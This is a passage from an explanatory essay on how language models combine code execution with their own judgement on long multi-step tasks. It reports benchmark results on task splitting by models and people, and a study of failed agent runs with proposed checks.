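Writing code made almost no difference unless a computer ran it. When the program gave the right answer, the models got that answer by working through the program themselves only about a third of the time. On these tasks, the models could often write a correct procedure but not carry it out, as the slip view predicts.

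However, just over half of the answers were still wrong when a computer ran the program. Those failures came mainly from the programs, since the computer does exactly what the code specifies. Running code removes most execution errors, but the model still has to find the procedure. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini but none of the strongest. Tong and colleagues did find, though, that the results generally held in smaller tests of frontier models.

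Running code can also make up for some missing training. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) reports that ordinary models that could run code repeatedly and build on the results outperformed the corresponding reasoning models on a set of eight tasks. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the surrounding software can also store and check intermediate results. That is much harder when they exist only in the model's written reasoning.

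### When each step needs judgement

Code can compare a paper's score with 0.7, but it can't reliably tell that a trial about "circadian disruption after transmeridian flights" concerns jet lag. For tasks that mix exact steps with judgement, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the long input outside the model's context and lets the model write code to handle it. The code can split the input, call a model to judge each piece, and combine the answers. With 200 papers, the model would write a short loop instead of making 200 decisions in a single answer.

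One of their tests, OOLONG, requires a model to sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories and then answer a question about the whole list. GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 when it read the list directly, 36 when it could write code but not call a model on separate entries, and 56 when it could do both. There were only 50 tasks, so chance could explain part of these differences. Unlike GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder did better with code alone than by reading directly, but it had to use keyword rules much like the one that failed on Ought's placebo descriptions.

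Code contributed more on a version that required comparing pairs of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the list directly, 44 with code alone, and 58 when the code could also call a model. A program can go through thousands of pairs without skipping or repeating any, while the model interprets each entry.

### Who finds the right split

Ought's staff and the researchers in both puzzle studies decided in advance how to divide their tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could do this itself on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. The table shows the percentage of problems GPT-5.2 solved without their system, when it chose how to split the problems itself, and when people gave it hints about how to split them.

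| Subject | Without the system | Its own split | With human hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

Letting the model divide the work itself greatly improved its results in chess and logic but seriously hurt them in mathematics and computer science. With hints, the same model did better in every subject than it did without the system, so most of the harm probably came from how it had divided the work. Models stronger than GPT-5.2 may divide it better.

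Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at having a model split the task itself. GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones and proposed how to combine their answers, with a vote at each stage. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But people still designed the repeated-splitting scheme, and there are well-known ways to split multiplication, so this is weak evidence about how well models would split unfamiliar tasks.

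A program will carry out a plan even if the plan is flawed. If the melatonin workflow never checks whether two papers report the same trial, it will count those participants twice, no matter how many votes it takes on each number. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this kind of failure in agents that understand the overall goal but leave out a necessary step or put the steps in the wrong order.

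In 56 of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier saved state would only have repeated it. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues judge that three kinds of checks could have addressed most of the faults: separate checkers that read this unused evidence, requirements fixed at the start, and fresh checks of the agents' beliefs against their environment. An AI model made the underlying assessments, and nobody reran the tasks with these checks in place, so their benefit is still a prediction. In the melatonin task, a check like this could flag included papers that share authors and participant numbers, so the researcher can look for duplicate trials before she trusts the total.
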